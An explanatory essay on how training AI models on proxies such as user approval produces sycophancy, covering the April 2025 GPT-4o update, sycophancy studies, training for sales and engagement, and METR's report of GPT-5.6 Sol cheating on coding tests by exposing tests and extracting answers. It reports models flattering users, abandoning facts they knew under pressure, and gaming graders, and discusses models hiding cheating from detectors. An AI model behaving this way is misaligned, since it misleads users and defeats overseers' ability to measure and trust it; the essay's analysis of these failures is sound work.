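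The goal is an answer that helps the person who asked. The target is the reader's choice of answer, and the objective is the reward model's score. Training therefore uses readers' immediate approval as a proxy for help. This works well when readers can check an answer on the spot, but badly for advice whose results take a year to appear. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes *sycophancy* as a model pursuing human approval by exploiting the quirks of the people judging it instead of giving better answers.

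Even a slight preference for flattery can have a large effect. Suppose someone asks about a business plan with a serious flaw, and 55% of readers prefer an answer that praises the plan to one that points out the flaw. The praise then leads by ln(55/45), or about 0.2. Developers usually subtract a penalty for straying from the original model, and β is the strength of that penalty. In theory, the best-scoring model gives each answer a probability proportional to

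original probability × e^(r/β)

where r is the answer's reward. The table assumes that the original model gave the two answers equally often.

| β | Share of answers that praise the plan |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 0.2 | 73% |
| 0.1 | 88% |
| 0.05 | 98% |

With a weak penalty, almost everyone gets praise, including the 45% who preferred criticism. As in the two-item shop, a more accurate model wouldn't help.

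### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. By Sunday 27 April, the company had noticed a problem with the update. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The update made ChatGPT flatter people, and OpenAI says it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness at the request of a user who pretended to have an eating disorder.

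OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first account, attributes the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In a longer account dated 2 May, OpenAI says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

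An example with made-up scores shows how harmless changes can add up. Suppose the primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal has a share w of the total weight, the flattering answer wins when

0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w > 0.8(1 − w) + 0.6w

which means w has to be more than a half. Three changes that each moved a fifth of the weight away from the primary signal would do nothing visible one at a time, but together they would put flattery first. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports an experiment that removed the thumbs signal alone.

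Before the release, OpenAI tested the model's abilities and safety, had experts try it, and gave it to a small number of users. Those users seemed to like the new version, based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between answers and how they used the product. None of the release tests specifically tracked sycophancy. Some of the experts said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because of the users' apparent approval.

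The user trial was unlikely to catch the fault, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If people press thumbs-up for flattery, a model trained on those ratings will also do well in a trial that counts them. The experts provided an independent judgement of whether the model met the goal, but OpenAI gave it less weight because it wasn't numerical.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when user trials look good. It also said it would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. *This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5 describes a reward signal meant to reduce sycophancy.

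GPT-5 seems to flatter less than GPT-4o. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) cites an audit in which Kirgis and colleagues held 20-turn conversations with both models in ChatGPT. The average intensity of overt praise or sycophancy, on a scale up to 3, was 1.66 for GPT-4o and 0.78 for GPT-5. Much else changed between the two models, so this doesn't show which remedy worked.

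### Flattery in newer models

Klem and Peters tested four newer models on quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They used 1,000 posts whose writers other users had judged to be at fault, and recorded whether each answer validated the writer, softened its criticism, or accepted the writer's account. They also told each of 1,000 quarrels from both sides. In one version of a quarrel, a 15-year-old is angry that his mother went out for drinks without making dinner, and in the other, the mother asks about her evening out. A model counted as sycophantic if it cleared both sides.

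The table combines the four measures. Developers and most researchers access a model through a programming interface, while the public uses an app or website.

| Model | Programming interface | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.3 | 63.6% | 81.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 45.4% | 63.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 47.1% | 57.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 68.3% | 60.5% |

The percentages depend on a broad definition of flattery. Comforting someone who behaved badly can be good manners. The models also had to give one of two verdicts, so they could not answer that neither the mother nor her child did anything wrong. The comparison between columns is more reliable, since the questions were the same. Three of the four models were more sycophantic in the product the public uses. Companies often add instructions there to make conversations warmer, though Klem and Peters could not tell which feature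 of the product caused the difference. In a review they cite, 96% of 113 studies had mainly used programming interfaces, so published figures may understate the sycophancy most people see.

Klem and Peters also cite Cheng and colleagues, who found that models endorse users' actions about 50% more often than humans do, and who report that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act considerately towards others and encourages dependence.

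Models also give in to pressure. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a stubborn user who held a false belief or assumed a stereotype was true, and who argued for up to 25 turns. The table shows how often each model ended up asserting the user's belief as true. The figures for false beliefs include the 2% to 8% of cases in which the model did not state the right answer at first.

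| Model | False belief, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

Ignorance doesn't explain most of this. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and in 83% of the cases where DeepSeek's model or Gemini gave in on a false belief, that reasoning contained the correct fact. The share was 50% for Claude Sonnet 5. In one conversation, DeepSeek's model finally agreed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. Its reasoning had described this as a lie and included a plan to add a correction, but the answer left the correction out.

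The study's 25-turn arguments about traffic lights are unlike most real conversations, and another model judged the answers, though it agreed with a human on 88 of 100 sampled turns. The study also can't show that training on approval caused the models to give in. Tang and colleagues included a model trained only to predict text, but it mostly repeated itself, so it couldn't serve as a comparison. It is still plausible, as they suggest, that the two kinds of question gave different results because developers train models not to endorse stereotypes but don't give them equivalent training in holding on to a fact when a user objects.

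### Training models to win customers, votes and likes

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, for success in a market instead of approval. Given a real product description, candidate biography or news article, each model wrote competing versions of a sales pitch, campaign speech or social media post, with instructions to stay faithful to the source. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played an audience of twenty characters who each chose the version they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority chose. In a variant, the model also learned to predict the characters' reasons.

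They tested the trained models on 1,024 new items per setting and used a larger OpenAI model to look for harmful content. The table shows the version that won most often in each setting.

| Setting | Wins against the untrained model | Harm | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales (Llama) | 56.3% | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Elections (Llama) | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
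| | | Populist language | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Social media (Qwen) | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| | | Encouraging unsafe acts | 1.60% | 1.86% |

The most worrying result was for social media, where posts with disinformation rose from about 17 in 1,024 to about 49, although nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. One post put the death toll from a bombing at 80, when the article had reported at least 78.

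The sales result is much weaker than El and Zou say in their summary. They report a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. But the 6.3 is how many percentage points the model's win rate was above 50%, and the 14.0% comes from a different training run. In the run that won most often, misrepresentation rose by about one pitch in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the same model.

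More successful models were not always more harmful. Training also made Llama's social media posts more popular, but disinformation in them fell from 7.8% to as low as 5.5%. El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described only by age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. Again, the trained models won more often, and misrepresentation and populist language rose. But disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. How much a model gains from misleading people seems to depend on its audience.

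The measure of disinformation is a crude proxy. It flags any number that isn't in the source, so it would count a correct figure added to a post as disinformation but miss an invented quotation.

A simulated audience also can't look anything up or send a product back. El and Zou recognise that real people might punish invented claims. They tested one of the sales models on people, who preferred its descriptions in 520 of 925 choices (56.2%), close to the 55.9% in the simulation. This is good evidence that the simulation predicted which pitch people would prefer. However, only 38 people took part, comparing 49 pairs of descriptions, and none received a product they could later regret buying. El and Zou did not test the speeches or posts on people.

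### When a program does the scoring

Replacing human judges with a program removes the reward for flattery, but the score can still differ from the goal. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, encountered this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test has over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR uses the results to estimate a model's *time horizon*, which is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time.

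GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes scored well without doing the task as intended. In one case, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the tests it would have to pass. In another, it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected such cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. The result depended heavily on how METR counted those attempts.

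| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | – |

METR does not consider any of these a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success rewards the model for cheating, but counting it as failure may underrate the model, which might have done some of the tasks without cheating. Leaving the attempts out removes all the data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate.

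METR tested the model but did not train it, so its results don't show where the cheating came from. Training on tasks that a program marks would be one obvious source, because a model that exploits a flaw in the marking gets the same reward as one that solves the problem. METR also thinks the wording of the tasks and instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

Penalising detected cheating may not solve the problem, because the detector then becomes another proxy. A model could improve its score either by cheating less or by hiding its cheating better. METR therefore finds it somewhat reassuring that the cheating was so easy to see, and approves of OpenAI's decision not to train the model on the content of its written reasoning. If later models appeared to behave much better, METR would worry that they had learned to avoid detection. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss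 of control* includes advice on checking whether training is hiding evidence of worse behaviour. One limitation of METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol is that OpenAI had the right to review and approve it, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

### Usage targets and advertising

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update show that the company trained the model for approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and looked at usage only in trials. But choosing which version to release partly by how much people use it still optimises weakly for usage. If a company tries many versions and keeps those that people return to most, its chatbot could gradually become more engaging without anyone setting that as the objective.

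How much a company gains from extra usage depends on what it sells. Suppose each reply costs 0.2p to compute and brings in 0.5p from adverts. A user asks how to fix a dripping tap, and the chatbot can either explain the repair in one reply or spread it over five.

| | One complete reply | Five partial replies |
|---|---|---|
| Company that sells adverts | +0.3p | +1.5p |
| Company that charges a monthly fee | −0.2p | −1.0p |

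A company that charges a monthly fee for a language model loses money when the model wastes users' time with needlessly long conversations, whereas a social media company spends almost nothing to show one more post. But the subscription company also needs users to renew, so if they enjoy flattery, it still has a reason to supply some.

Advertising could create a further conflict if a company rewarded its chatbot for sales. A reader can usually recognise an advert beside a post, but may not notice that a sentence in an answer favours one product. In El and Zou's experiment, one model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou also found that OpenAI's service for customising models blocked an attempt to train one on election material, but had no comparable restriction on training for sales or social media engagement.

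### Asking people what they want

A chatbot can also ask users what they want, whereas a feed's ranking model has to infer why they clicked. Someone learning Spanish could tell the chatbot in advance to correct every mistake, even if she gets annoyed. She might later give a correction a thumbs-down out of annoyance, but her earlier instruction is better evidence of what she wants. The instruction is also more precise than the choice of values that researchers have used to re-rank feeds, because she can explain when it applies and change it.

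OpenAI already lets users give ChatGPT standing instructions. After withdrawing the update, the company said users would also be able to choose between several default personalities and give feedback to influence a conversation as it happens. These options could help people who want candour, but everyone else would keep the default, including people who have never noticed the flattery and so have no reason to change it.

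Asking people for feedback in words doesn't guarantee a better objective. El and Zou's variant, which trained models on the audience's reasons as well as its choices, did not reduce harm on average. This isn't surprising, since the reasons explained why a character would buy a product or support a candidate, not whether the text had informed them well. A developer has to ask whether the text achieved its goal, preferably after the person has had time to find out. For the business plan, a developer might ask a month later whether the advice was useful. Few people would reply, but their answers could show whether advice that got a thumbs-up had also helped.

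The chatbot also has to keep following the person's instructions. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, 44% of emotional appeals led the model to weaken its position, compared with 22% of plain objections. A model that gives way like this might abandon the Spanish learner's instruction as soon as she sounded upset. The models were given no instructions about disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show how much a request for candour would help.

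As with political feeds, what a user wants, even on reflection, may be bad for other people. The mother in the Reddit quarrel has an interest in what a chatbot tells her child, but she isn't in the conversation.
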